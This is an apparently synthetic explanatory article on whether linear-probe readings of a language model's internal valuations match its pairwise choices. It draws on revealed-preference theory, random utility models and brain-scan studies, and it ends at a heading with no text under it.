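# Do internally decoded valuations match the choices language models make?

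## Two ways to find out what a language model prefers

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of writing to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. When told to pick one of two options, a model picks some kinds of thing far more often than others, and researchers call these tendencies its preferences. They estimate them in two ways. The first is to infer what the model values from what it picks, which economists call a revealed preference. The second is to take the numbers the model computes while processing an option and derive from them a score for how favourably the model represents that option. This score is called a decoded valuation, or internal reading. If both methods measured the same thing without error, they would rank options alike. How closely the rankings agree bears on whether anyone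 can check an AI system's values by looking inside it.

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, applied both methods to Gemma-3-27B, a Google model whose internals anyone can download and inspect. They showed the model two tasks at a time and told it to choose one and complete it. The tasks included writing a comic story set in the world of the television series *Outlander* and explaining how to bribe disgruntled employees into a leak. Over many such choices, the story ranked among the model's favourite tasks and the bribery request among its least favourite. The researchers also gave the model each task by itself, in a prompt with no rival option and no request to choose, as described in the project's earlier research report, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*. A small trained decoder, called a probe,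 then turned the model's internal numbers into a score for that task.

On a pair this lopsided, the probe should also rank the story first. But the pool also contains a request to name three types of renewable energy and a request to explain machine learning in simple words, and the two methods could easily disagree on a pair like that. The choice depends on things that neither description contains: which task came first, what the alternative was, and some randomness in how the model produces its answer. The probe may have learned to detect something that merely correlates with being preferred, such as being a maths problem. The model may also represent one task as better but choose on some other basis.

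### From text to activations to an answer

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 62 of them in Gemma-3-27B. Each layer adds its result to the vector that came in. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for studying model internals, write the step (leaving out some rescaling) in a form that comes down to

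x(next layer) = x + attention output + feed-forward output

where the attention part brings in information from other tokens and the feed-forward part works on each token position separately. The running vector x is the residual stream. In Gemma-3-27B it has 5,376 entries at every token position. "Activations" is the general word for these and the other numbers a model computes on the way to an answer.

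After the last layer the model converts the final vector into one raw score, a logit, for every token it could produce next. A standard formula turns logits into probabilities, and a setting called temperature, T, controls how sharply:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where zᵢ is the logit of token i. Suppose "A" and "B" are the only serious candidates and the logit for "A" is higher by 1. At temperature 1 the model answers "A" 73% of the time, at temperature 2 it does so 62% of the time, and as the temperature approaches zero it answers "A" always. At zero, then, a faint lean and an overwhelming one look the same from outside, which is a good reason to measure preferences at a higher setting.

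A linear probe is about the simplest decoder there is. It takes a residual-stream vector x from one layer and one token position and returns

reading = w · x + b

The researchers fit the weights w and the constant b to labelled examples and leave the model itself unchanged. Gilg and colleagues took x from Gemma at the token that ends the user's message, after the model has processed the whole task but before it begins its reply. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the reading depends on how far x lies along it. They fitted the 5,376 weights in w to 4,000 tasks. A probe with more weights than training tasks can reproduce its training labels perfectly, including any errors, so they penalised large weights and evaluated the probe on tasks left out of the fitting.

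Even a probe that does well on new tasks shows only that the information is present in the activations. The model may not use that information. As Zhang and colleagues put it, "Decodability is not causality." Researchers usually investigate this by steering, which means adding a chosen vector to the activations while the model processes a prompt and checking whether the output changes. In the two-task setting, Gilg and colleagues added the probe's direction at the tokens of one task and subtracted it at the tokens of the other.

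A language model's preferences also depend on the character, or persona, it is playing. A chatbot plays a helpful assistant by default, but a prompt or further training (fine-tuning) can replace that persona with another. The personas in the Gemma experiments included Damien Kross, who enjoys cruelty for its own sake, and a slacker who wants whichever task is over sooner. The utilities fitted to Kross's choices had a slight negative correlation (−0.15) with those of the default assistant. A claim about what Gemma prefers therefore needs to specify the persona, and choices made under one persona are a poor test of valuations decoded under another.

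### From single choices to a scale

Gilg and colleagues built their choice measurements on a procedure from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which used 500 short outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". The model receives two outcomes, presented as observations about the state of the world and labeled Option A and Option B, and must answer with one letter to indicate which implied state it would prefer. This is a forced choice, so the model may not answer "neither" or "it depends".

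One answer is weak evidence, so in most of their experiments the researchers ran each prompt ten times at temperature 1.0. They also swapped the two options, because models sometimes favour one letter regardless of the option it labels. Then they counted how often the model chose each outcome, whichever letter it had. If the model chooses the kayak over a horse in nine of ten answers when the kayak comes first and in five of ten when it comes second, the kayak's choice frequency is 14 out of 20, or 0.7.

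Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, and twenty answers to each would mean about two and a half million queries. Mazeika and colleagues therefore started with a random selection of pairs, computed provisional scores, and then asked mostly about outcomes that had similar scores and few comparisons so far. Finally, they fitted a random utility model, in which an outcome's value varies from trial to trial around an average, and took that average as the outcome's fitted utility. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores. The fitted utilities also predict the language model's choices on pairs it was never asked about, and the share of held-out choices they predict correctly measures how well a single scale describes its behaviour.

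Swapping the positions of the two options affects what the scores mean. Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, either $3,000 or a car, and it answered "A" whichever option was labeled A. It chose the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car in both orders when the amount was $1,000. They interpret the repeated "A" answers as the model's way of expressing indifference when the prompt doesn't offer that as an answer. They also found that averaging over the two orders made fitted utilities better at predicting held-out choices.

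The same facts could also be explained more simply by a fixed bias towards one letter, which would decide the choice when the model's preference is weak and be outweighed when it is strong, whether or not the bias expresses anything. If so, averaging over the two orders cancels the bias but also makes a real preference look weaker. Suppose the model leans towards the money by 0.5 on the logit scale and towards the letter "A" by 3. The money then wins 97% of the time when listed first and 8% when listed second. The average is 52%, almost a tie, whereas without the bias the money would have won 62% of the time. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, instead randomised the positions and estimated the bias as a separate term in their statistical model. Several of the 20 models they tested had large position biases.

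Forced choice also combines strength of preference, indifference and uncertainty into a single outcome, as *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out. Repeated sampling recovers some information about strength, since a weak preference tends to produce mixed answers, but it cannot distinguish a model that rates two options equally from one that has no settled view of either.

### Saying, picking, representing and faring well

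What a model says it values is the easiest evidence to collect, because a researcher only has to ask for its principles and record the reply. The model's choices can differ from what it says, as people's can. Studies draw the line between stated and revealed preferences in different places. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, count the principles a model articulates in response to abstract prompts as stated preferences, and its decisions in concrete scenarios as revealed preferences. Wang and colleagues object that a decision about a hypothetical trolley has no consequences for the model, and they accept a choice as revealed only if the model must then carry it out. In their experiments, a model picks one of two questions and then has to answer it. By that standard, the kayak comparisons measure stated preferences, because the model never receives a kayak, and Mazeika and colleagues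 themselves describe their method as mainly one of stated preference. The Gemma choices count as revealed, because the model goes on to do the task it picked. It is much less clear whether a model gives anything up by doing a task, as a shopper gives up money to buy something. Since studies use "revealed" differently, what the model had to do after answering is a more informative basis for comparing them than the label.

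The probe's reading differs from both because the researcher computes it, using a decoder they trained. It counts as a valuation only if it tracks how favourably the model represents an option, rather than what the option is like. Gilg and colleagues illustrate the distinction with ice cream, which a mind can represent as good or as cold. In a heatwave, cold things are also good, so a decoder trained on heatwave data could pick up either.

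What would be good for the model, if anything, is a further question, and philosophers disagree about how to answer it even for people. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, discuss three theories. Hedonism holds that welfare consists in pleasure and the absence of pain, desire-satisfaction theories that it consists in getting what one wants, and objective-list theories that it consists in having certain goods whether one wants them or not. Choices bear directly on welfare only under desire-satisfaction theories, and then only if they express desires. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, adds that an internal state that tracks good and bad need not be pleasant or unpleasant. It might encode a goal or a judgement about value, or it might belong to a role, as when an actor keeps track of an injured character's pain without feeling any. Gilg and colleagues state that their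 results do not test welfare. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, compared models' verbal reports with their behaviour in a virtual environment and remain uncertain whether they measured welfare at all. Even a perfect match between a model's choices and its decoded valuations would not resolve that uncertainty.

### The circularity problem

To decode a model's valuations from its activations, Mazeika and colleagues collected the model's choices, fitted utilities to them, and trained probes to predict those utilities. They then tested how well the probes accounted for the model's choices. In the larger models, the probes did nearly as well as the fitted utilities. This agreement is only modestly surprising, because the probes were trained to predict utilities that were themselves fitted to the choices. A model also computes its choices from its activations,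 so the activations must contain, in some form, enough information to predict the choices. The result does show that a linear probe can extract much of this information from one option at a time.

A probe can do well on new tasks just by recognising what kind of tasks they are. Gemma-3-27B strongly prefers maths and fiction and strongly avoids harmful requests, according to *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*. If the test set contains new maths problems and new harmful requests, a probe that has only learned to tell maths from crime will get most of those pairs right. Gilg and colleagues tested their probe on separate tasks, with utilities from a second, independent round of choices. Shared noise therefore can't explain the match, but the probe could still be relying on the kind of task.

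More informative tests weaken the link between the choices used in training and the ones used in the comparison. One is to train the probe on thirteen topics and check whether it can rank tasks within a fourteenth. Gilg and colleagues also trained a second probe on the output of a text encoder, a separate model that turns a passage into a vector representing its content. Anyone could make this second probe's predictions without looking inside Gemma, so the important result is the gap between the two probes' performance. The size of that gap depends on the encoder. The project's first report used a small one, and the later paper used a much larger one, which makes the comparison fairer. Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that even the encoder's output may contain some evaluative information.

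Another approach keeps the task fixed and changes the preference. If a prompt tells the model that it hates cheese, a probe that detects cheese should return about the same number as before, while a valuation of a cheese-related task should drop. However, the prompt also changes the text the model reads, so a probe might just be detecting that the task mentions something the prompt disparaged. Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that their tests do not hold every descriptive feature of the context constant.

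Readings derived without using the model's choices avoid the problem. In work that Williams reviews, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic had a model process short stories about characters in 171 different emotional states and derived a direction for each emotion from the average activations. Because this procedure doesn't fit the directions to the model's choices, agreement with those choices would be stronger evidence. Disagreement would be harder to interpret, because a direction that represents joy in a story may have little to do with which task a model would rather do.

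Steering changes the model's activations instead of using them to predict its choices. If adding the probe's direction to the activations on one task's tokens makes the model pick that task, the direction can influence choice, regardless of how researchers found it. A large enough change might still work through a mechanism that plays little part in the model's ordinary choices, so the size of the change matters, as does a comparison with random directions of equal strength.

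## What choices must look like for one utility scale to describe them

A utility scale gives every option one number, and an agent follows the scale if it always takes the available option with the highest number. Some sets of choices fit no scale. For example, if a model picks a kayak over a horse, the horse over a car, and the car over the kayak, the kayak would need a higher number than itself. Economists and psychologists have worked out which patterns of choice a scale can reproduce, both for agents that always give the same answer and for agents whose answers vary. Their results apply to probes because a probe that returns one number per option is a utility scale. If a model's choices fit no scale, improving the probe will not make it match them.

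### Consistent purchases and Afriat's theorem

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed inferring a consumer's preferences from purchases alone. A shopper who buys one basket when she could have afforded another shows that she likes the first at least as much. Samuelson's weak axiom rules out a direct reversal, in which she buys basket x when she could afford y and on another day buys y when she could afford x. Comparing two baskets at a time misses longer loops, such as choosing x over y, y over z, and z over x. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker therefore extended the ban to loops of any length.

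The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, also leaves room for indifference. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, build it from two relations. Write xₜ for the basket bought on occasion t, pₜ for the prices that day, and p · x for the cost of basket x at prices p. Then

xₜ R xₛ if pₜ · xₛ ≤ pₜ · xₜ (basket s cost no more than the basket she bought)

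xₜ P xₛ if pₜ · xₛ < pₜ · xₜ (basket s cost less)

GARP holds if there is no chain x₁ R x₂ R … R x_K for which x_K P x₁. Anyone who maximises a utility function U and prefers more to less must satisfy GARP, because a chain that violated it would imply U(x₁) ≥ U(x₂) ≥ … ≥ U(x_K) > U(x₁), which is impossible. The assumption that more is better is needed because a utility function that rates all baskets equally is compatible with any purchases.

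Sydney Afriat proved the converse in 1967. For any finite set of purchases, GARP holds exactly when some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function explains all of them. It also holds exactly when there are numbers uₜ and positive numbers λₜ such that, for every pair of occasions,

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ · (xₛ − xₜ)

*A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (2019) recounts that Hal Varian interpreted uₜ as the shopper's utility on occasion t and λₜ as the utility of an extra dollar. Basket s can then be better than basket t by at most the utility of the extra money it would have cost on occasion t. Linear programming can find values of uₜ and λₜ that satisfy these bounds. Taking the lowest bound at each possible basket x gives a utility function that fits the data, U(x) = minₜ {uₜ + λₜ pₜ · (x − xₜ)}.

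The theorem guarantees that a suitable function exists, but not that it is unique or that anything in the shopper's head resembles it.

### A violation in numbers

*On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (Echenique, 2021) gives an example with two goods, presented here in round numbers. In week 1 apples cost $1 and pears $2, and a shopper spends $20 on 4 apples and 8 pears. In week 2 the prices swap, and she spends $20 on 10 apples.

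| | Cost at week 1 prices | Cost at week 2 prices |
|---|---|---|
| 4 apples and 8 pears | $20 (bought) | $16 |
| 10 apples | $10 | $20 (bought) |

In week 1 she chose the mixed basket when she could have bought the ten apples for only $10, so the mixed basket must have the higher utility. In week 2 she chose the ten apples when she could have bought the mixed basket for only $16, so the ten apples must have the higher utility. No utility scale on which more is better can meet both requirements. With only two goods, every violation of GARP contains a direct reversal like this one, so the weak axiom is enough to detect it.

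Real purchases often violate GARP, and economists want to measure how badly. Suppose an analyst counts a basket as affordable only if it cost at most a fraction e of what the shopper spent. At e = 0.9, the limit is $18 and both comparisons still hold. Just below e = 0.8, the limit falls under $16 and the comparison from week 2 no longer counts, which removes the contradiction. The threshold, here 0.8, is the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), which Afriat introduced for consumers in 1973. Data that satisfy GARP have a CCEI of 1.

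Many empirical papers describe a CCEI of 0.8 as wasting 20% of one's income. Echenique objects that waste presupposes a goal the shopper could have reached for less, and no utility function fits her choices. Even if she only wanted to own both baskets, the 20% figure is wrong, because buying each in the week when it was cheaper would have cost $26 instead of $40, a saving of 35%. We can defend only the narrower interpretation that some utility function exists on which, each week, no basket costing less than 80% of what she spent would have been better than the one she bought.

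The index is also a poor measure of how often preferences change. Echenique imagines Alice, who follows one set of preferences in nine periods out of ten and a different set in the tenth, and Bob, who alternates between the same two sets. Both have a CCEI of 0.8. A language model that occasionally adopts another persona could likewise get the same score as one that does so half the time.

Someone who maximises utility can still violate GARP if goods come only in whole units. In an example from Dziewulski and colleagues, two items cost $3 and $2, the prices then swap, and the shopper buys the $3 item both times. If she likes the items equally and $3 will buy only one of them, she did as well as she could each time, because the extra dollar she spent had no other use.

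Most preference experiments on language models offer pairs of options without prices. Marcel Richter showed in 1966 that the same logic covers choices from any collection of menus. A chosen option is revealed preferred to everything else on its menu, and the choices fit a preference ordering if no cycle of these preferences includes a strict one. When an agent gives one fixed answer to every pair, this condition is ordinary transitivity. If the choices meet it, they rank the options, and any numbers in the same order can serve as utilities.

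This test is easy to pass. Choices that pass it can be described by a utility scale, but that scale need not measure value. For example, a program that always picked the option with the shorter description would be perfectly transitive (apart from ties), with a utility equal to minus the number of characters.

### Fixed values plus noise

A language model sampled above temperature zero has no single answer to a pair, so the theory has to deal in probabilities. Write P(a,b) for the probability that the agent picks a when offered a and b, so that P(a,b) + P(b,a) = 1. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone supposed that an option's value on each trial is a draw from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that the agent picks the option with the higher draw. If the draws are independent,

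P(a,b) = Φ( (μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Researchers often give every option the same σ. Mazeika and colleagues, whose fitted utilities for kayaks and poverty rates came up earlier, estimated a separate mean and spread for each outcome.

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952 gave each option a positive strength v and set

P(a,b) = vₐ / (vₐ + v_b)

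R. Duncan Luce extended this to menus of any size in 1959, with the probability of a equal to vₐ divided by the sum of the strengths of everything on offer. He derived the rule from an axiom: the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is on the menu. Daniel McFadden arrived at the same formula in the 1970s by adding random noise to a fixed utility u. If the noise terms are independent and follow a particular skewed bell curve, the Gumbel distribution, the result is the logit model,

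P(a from menu S) = exp(uₐ) / Σ exp(uⱼ), summed over every option j in S

which is Luce's rule with v = exp(u).

For pairs, the normal (Thurstone) and logistic (Bradley–Terry) versions are hard to tell apart. Suppose a beats b 75% of the time and b beats c 75% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, the 3-to-1 odds multiply to 9 to 1, so a beats c 90% of the time. Thurstone's formula with equal spreads gives 91%.

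Menus with more than two options show how strong an assumption Luce's axiom is. Suppose a commuter takes the car and a red bus equally often, and the bus company adds a blue bus on the same route. Luce's axiom keeps the odds between the car and the red bus at one to one, so if the two buses are equally attractive, the commuter should choose each of the three options a third of the time. But a commuter who doesn't care about the color of the bus would still drive half the time.

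Language models use the same logit formula to turn logits into token probabilities, so they obey Luce's rule by construction, but only for tokens within a single prompt. In a forced choice between a kayak and a horse, the tokens are "A" and "B", and the model computes their logits afresh from the whole prompt. The architecture does not guarantee that the gap between those logits equals a fixed number for the kayak minus a fixed number for the horse.

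### A draw among whole rankings

H. D. Block and Jacob Marschak studied a more general kind of random utility around 1960. On each trial the agent draws a complete set of utilities, one for every option, and picks the best option available under that draw. If ties never occur, only the order matters, so

P(a,b) = total probability of all rankings that put a above b

Block and Marschak found conditions that such probabilities must satisfy, and Jean-Claude Falmagne proved in 1978 that the conditions are also sufficient when a researcher knows the choice probabilities for every menu. Stoye (2019), in *Revealed Stochastic Preference*, describes the model as a draw from a population of "choice types", each of which is rational and always makes the same choice from a given menu. The population may be many people or the changing states of one person.

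Thurstone's model and the logit model are special cases of the random utility model, because adding independent noise to fixed values also produces a ranking on every trial. Their rankings scatter around the one given by the fixed values, whereas the general model may have no central ranking. In *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023) describe a politician who tosses a coin each time he voices an opinion to decide whether to be an unflinching republican or an astute socialist. His choices fit the random utility model exactly, but they doubt that anyone would call him rational.

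Now take three options and let the agent follow the rankings abc, bca and cab a third of the time each.

| Ranking | a over b | b over c | c over a |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | yes | yes | no |
| b, c, a | no | yes | yes |
| c, a, b | yes | no | yes |
| Probability | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The agent has a transitive ranking on every trial, but its majority choices form a cycle. A single utility scale would have to satisfy u(a) > u(b) > u(c) > u(a), which is impossible, so it can match at most two of the three majorities. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices matches none of them. All three options win equally often overall, so the model gives them equal utilities, as if the agent were indifferent, and predicts an even split on every pair when the true split is two to one.

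The Marquis de Condorcet found this pattern in voting in 1785, and individuals can show it too. Ok and Tserenjigmid reanalysed choice data from 26 experimental subjects and found four whose majority choices were intransitive even though their choices fitted a random utility model.

Mixtures can also distort the strength of preferences without producing a circle. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) reports a snack experiment in which people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks only 61% of the time. If one scale placed KitKat far above M&M's and M&M's above fruit snacks, the preference for KitKat over fruit snacks should be the strongest of the three. Si shows that a population in which everyone always follows a fixed ranking would produce the same numbers: 58% rank KitKat, M&M's, fruit; 23% fruit, KitKat, M&M's;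 16% fruit, M&M's, KitKat; and 3% KitKat, fruit, M&M's. Anyone who pooled Gemma's choices as the default assistant with its choices as Damien Kross would create a mixture like this, and might mistake it for one set of confused preferences.

### Three conditions on choice probabilities

Researchers can test these models without estimating utilities, by checking inequalities among the choice probabilities. Suppose P(a,b) and P(b,c) are both at least one half.

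- Weak stochastic transitivity requires P(a,c) ≥ 1/2.
- Strong stochastic transitivity requires P(a,c) to be at least as large as the larger of P(a,b) and P(b,c), and strictly larger if both of those exceed one half.

An intermediate version, moderate transitivity, requires roughly that P(a,c) exceed the smaller of the two.

The triangle inequality comes from the idea of a draw among rankings. Of the statements "a over b", "b over c" and "c over a", any one ranking makes at most two true. However often each ranking comes up, then, the three probabilities cannot add up to more than 2. Substituting 1 − P(a,c) for P(c,a) gives the usual form,

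P(a,b) + P(b,c) − P(a,c) ≤ 1

Stoye's general condition, which he takes from McFadden and Marcel Richter, extends this reasoning to any list of choices. The sum of their probabilities cannot exceed the largest number of those choices that a single fixed ranking could produce. With up to five options, pairwise choices are consistent with a random draw among rankings exactly when every triple satisfies the triangle inequalities. With more options, further inequalities apply, and listing them all is in general computationally infeasible. For 500 outcomes, a failed triangle inequality therefore rules out a draw among rankings, but satisfying all the triangle inequalities does not establish one.

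| Model | Weak transitivity | Strong transitivity | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, Luce, logit | holds | holds | holds |
| Thurstone, equal spreads | holds | holds | holds |
| Thurstone, unequal spreads | holds | can fail | holds |
| Any draw among rankings | can fail | can fail | holds |
| One score per option, with some pairs harder to compare than others | holds | can fail | can fail |

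Thurstone's model with unequal spreads is the interesting case for fitted utilities because each option has a well-defined average value. Suppose options A, B and C have means of 1.0, 0.9 and 0, and standard deviations of 3, 0.3 and 0.3. A might be a vaguely worded task whose appeal depends on how a language model happens to interpret it.

- A over B: Φ(0.1 / √(9 + 0.09)) = Φ(0.03) = 0.51
- B over C: Φ(0.9 / √(0.09 + 0.09)) = Φ(2.12) = 0.98
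- A over C: Φ(1.0 / √(9 + 0.09)) = Φ(0.33) = 0.63

In each pair, the option with the higher average value wins most of the time, so weak transitivity holds. Strong transitivity requires A to beat C at least 98% of the time, but A does so only 63% of the time. A has the highest average value, but its value varies so much that it often falls below C's.

Pairs can also differ in how hard they are to compare. Si's example is a new professor buying a laptop, who finds it easy to choose between two that differ only in colour and hard to choose between two brands with different operating systems, speeds and storage. The corresponding model divides the gap in utility by a difficulty c(a,b) specific to the pair:

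P(a,b) = F( (u(a) − u(b)) / c(a,b) )

where F is an increasing function with F(0) = 1/2. If difficulty behaves like a distance, so that a and c cannot be very hard to compare when each is easy to compare with b, moderate transitivity still holds. If difficulty can take any value, only weak transitivity is left. Probabilities of 0.9 for a over b, 0.9 for b over c and 0.6 for a over c are then possible, whereas no draw among rankings could produce them, since 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2.

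These cases show that weak transitivity and the triangle inequality are independent. The circular mixture fails weak transitivity but satisfies the triangle inequality, exactly at its limit, while the 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 pattern satisfies weak transitivity but fails the triangle inequality. In a commentary on Kalenscher and colleagues' *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) treat the two conditions as different ways of making "transitive preferences" precise when behaviour varies. A researcher who reports that a model's choices are or aren't transitive has to specify which condition they tested.

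Changing the temperature can change whether a model's choices satisfy the triangle inequality, but not whether they satisfy weak or strong transitivity. Suppose a researcher computes P(a,b) from the logits of the two answer tokens. Dividing every gap between logits by a positive temperature T never moves a probability across one half or changes which of two probabilities is larger, so each form of transitivity holds at every positive temperature or at none. The triangle inequality also depends on how large the probabilities are. If a model chooses a over b, b over c, and c over a, each 60% of the time, the three probabilities sum to 1.8, which is within the inequality's limit of 2. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises each probability to 69% and the sum to 2.08, so the same logits now violate the inequality.

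If a model has a constant bias towards one letter, averaging over both option orders weakens its preferences but doesn't change their ranking by strength, so choices that satisfied strong transitivity still do. But if the bias varies from pair to pair, the averaged choices can violate strong transitivity.

All these conditions concern true probabilities, but an experimenter who samples answers sees only frequencies. If a model prefers a to b 60% of the time, a sample of twenty answers will show a majority for b about one time in eight, so some apparent circles will arise by chance. A test that finds no significant violation may also just have too little data, as Toyoda (2026) points out in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*. Toyoda's test assumes that weak transitivity fails and checks whether the data are strong enough to reject that assumption. Song, Jennings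 and Davis-Stober (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, avoid sampling error by taking the probabilities directly from the answer tokens of the 20 language models they test.

### What one number per option can match

Suppose a probe reads each option in a separate prompt and assigns it a number r without error. The prediction that the model will usually pick the option with the higher r can be correct for every pair only if the model's choices satisfy weak transitivity. Song and colleagues give this as the necessary and sufficient condition for a utility function to reproduce all the majority choices. If those choices form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A, at least one prediction in the cycle must be wrong, however accurate the probe is.

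Matching how often the model picks each option is harder. It requires a single rule that turns any two readings into a probability and responds to an increase in either one. Si notes that when a researcher has data on every pair, such a rule exists exactly when strong transitivity holds. The popular rule, a logistic curve applied to r(a) − r(b), also requires odds to multiply along a chain, as 3 to 1 and 3 to 1 gave 9 to 1. A probe could therefore order all the options correctly and still give poor probabilities because the researcher picked the wrong curve.

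In the example with unequal spreads, a probe that returned the true means would rank A, B and C correctly and predict every majority. No curve could recover the probabilities from those means, because A is further above C than B is, yet A beats C less often than B does. A probe that also returned each option's spread could recover all three probabilities, but most probes are built to return only one number per option.

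The example also shows that fitted utilities can rank options incorrectly. With equal numbers of trials on each pair, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks options by their total wins. B wins 73% of its comparisons overall and A wins 57%, because B almost always beats C. The fit therefore ranks B first and predicts that B beats A about 62% of the time, although A wins 51% of those trials and has the higher mean. A perfect reading of the means would put A above B, contrary to these utilities, and a probe trained on the utilities would learn the wrong order.

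Pairs that are hard to compare create a different kind of apparent mismatch. A probe might rate one task far above another while the language model picks it only 60% of the time. The logit model implies that the two tasks are close in value, so the probe looks wrong, but the large gap could be real if the language model finds the tasks hard to compare. The choice frequency for that pair can't distinguish these explanations, but choices on other pairs can help. If both tasks are easy to compare with a third, and those comparisons place the two far apart in value, difficulty is the better explanation. Difficulty doesn't always explain such choices, though. In Si's snack data, a mixture of steady preferences accounted for them better.

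These conditions matter even more when there are hundreds of options, because researchers never ask about most of the pairs and use the utility scale to infer the missing choices. If a beats b 80% of the time and b beats c 70% of the time, strong transitivity guarantees that a beats c at least 80% of the time. Weak transitivity guarantees only that a beats c at least 50% of the time. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) proves that the weak and moderate conditions do not allow meaningful estimates of choice probabilities when comparisons are sparse.

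All of these limits apply when the probe reads one option at a time. If the rival option is also in the prompt, the reading for a can depend on whether the rival is b or c. Such a probe can match any pattern of pairwise choices, including circular ones, because it assigns a value to a-when-offered-with-b rather than to a alone. A decoded valuation is then hard to distinguish from a decoded decision.

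## How measurement error lowers the match between a reading and a choice

Suppose a language model's choices fit a single utility scale and a probe targets exactly the values on that scale. The probe's readings and the model's choices will still disagree about some pairs, because researchers estimate the utilities from a limited number of noisy choices and the probe's direction from a limited number of tasks. A mismatch is evidence about the model's values only if it is larger than these errors alone would produce. Neuroscientists and economists have addressed the same problem when trying to predict people's choices from brain scans.

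### Choices and brain scans

Levy, Lazzaro and colleagues (2011), in *Choice from Non-Choice*, put 12 people in an MRI scanner, which measures blood oxygen as an indirect sign of activity in about 250,000 small cubes of brain. To find where in each brain to look, they first gave each person $40 and showed them 128 lotteries that each added or took away $2. Within two areas that earlier studies had linked to value, the medial prefrontal cortex and the striatum, they kept the cubes that responded more to wins than to losses.

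The participants then looked at 20 goods: films, books, posters, CDs, stationery and five lottery tickets. Each good appeared 12 times, and the researchers told participants to think about how many dollars it was worth. One of the 12 times, to keep them alert, participants also had to choose between the good and a sum of money. The researchers discarded that scan, which left 11 scans per good without a choice. The participants did not know that they would later choose among the goods. Outside the scanner, they chose between the goods in each of the 190 possible pairs twice, with left and right swapped, and they received the good they had picked on one randomly selected trial.

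The Gemma experiments have much the same design, since the probe reads each task alone and the choices come from separate prompts. The brain study is cleaner in one respect, because it used lotteries rather than choices among the goods to determine which parts of the brain to read. Any agreement between the brain readings and those choices is therefore not circular.

The participants chose consistently. Their choices were transitive in 96% of triplets, and they switched their answer on only 9.3% of repeated pairs. Levy and colleagues ranked each person's goods by average brain activity and predicted that the person would pick the higher-ranked one. Predictions from prefrontal activity were right 56% of the time overall and 83% of the time for the pairs furthest apart in the ranking. The 83% figure is uncertain because it is based on only 24 choices, two from each of 12 people between their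 top and bottom goods. Activity in the occipital cortex, a visual area used as a control, predicted choices no better than chance.

Some wrong predictions had causes other than scanner error. For example, someone can value a film highly but not pick it because they already own it. When the researchers left out goods that participants owned or had never heard of, accuracy rose by one percentage point, to 57%. In *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices*, Smith, Bernheim and colleagues (2014) used choice data to select brain locations and reached 61% accuracy on choices not used in the fitting.

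### A model of value, noise and scanner error

Webb, Levy and colleagues (2019, *Neural Random Utility*) reanalysed the data to explain why people who chose so consistently were so hard to predict. Their statistical model adds noise at each stage between a person's value for a good and the researcher's prediction.

The first stage is value itself, which fluctuates. On occasion t, the value of good i is its average Vᵢ plus a deviation:

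vᵢₜ = Vᵢ + νᵢₜ

The brain then has to compare two values and act on the result, and this process adds noise of its own:

uᵢₜ = vᵢₜ + ηᵢₜ

The person picks whichever good has the higher u. If both kinds of noise follow bell curves, choices follow Thurstone's formula, where Vᵢ and Vⱼ are the means and σ, in the denominator, is the standard deviation of all this noise combined. A scan taken at the moment of choice could in principle capture the fluctuation in value, leaving only the comparison noise unmeasured. Levy and colleagues scanned people beforehand, so they could at best measure the averages.

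The scanner contributes the remaining error. On viewing m, its signal is

Bᵢₘ = a + γvᵢₘ + μᵢₘ

where γ converts value into signal and μ is measurement error. Webb and colleagues define this error broadly. It includes the technical limits of the scanner, but also any failure to select the parts of the brain that really encode value. They average the 11 signals for each good and subtract one average from the other to get ΔB. In slides on an earlier version of the work, Webb, Glimcher and colleagues (2013), in *Neural Random Utility and Measured Value*, derive how much the averaging helps: the error in ΔB has 2/11 of the variance of the error in a single scan. (There are two goods, and averaging divides each one's error variance by 11.)

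Putting the stages together gives a probit equation, meaning one that uses the bell curve Φ to turn a score into a probability:

P(i over j) = Φ( (ΔB/γ − e) / σ )

Here e is the gap between the value difference estimated from the scans and the real difference in average value. It contains the averaged scanner error and any fluctuation in value that the 11 viewings did not average out.

The repeated choices let us estimate the measurement error e. Each pair has one ΔB, so e is the same for both choices, while the noise in σ is new each time. Noisy choosing is a good explanation when someone picks against the brain reading once and with it once, but if people regularly pick against it both times, the reading itself must be inaccurate.

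### What the correction found

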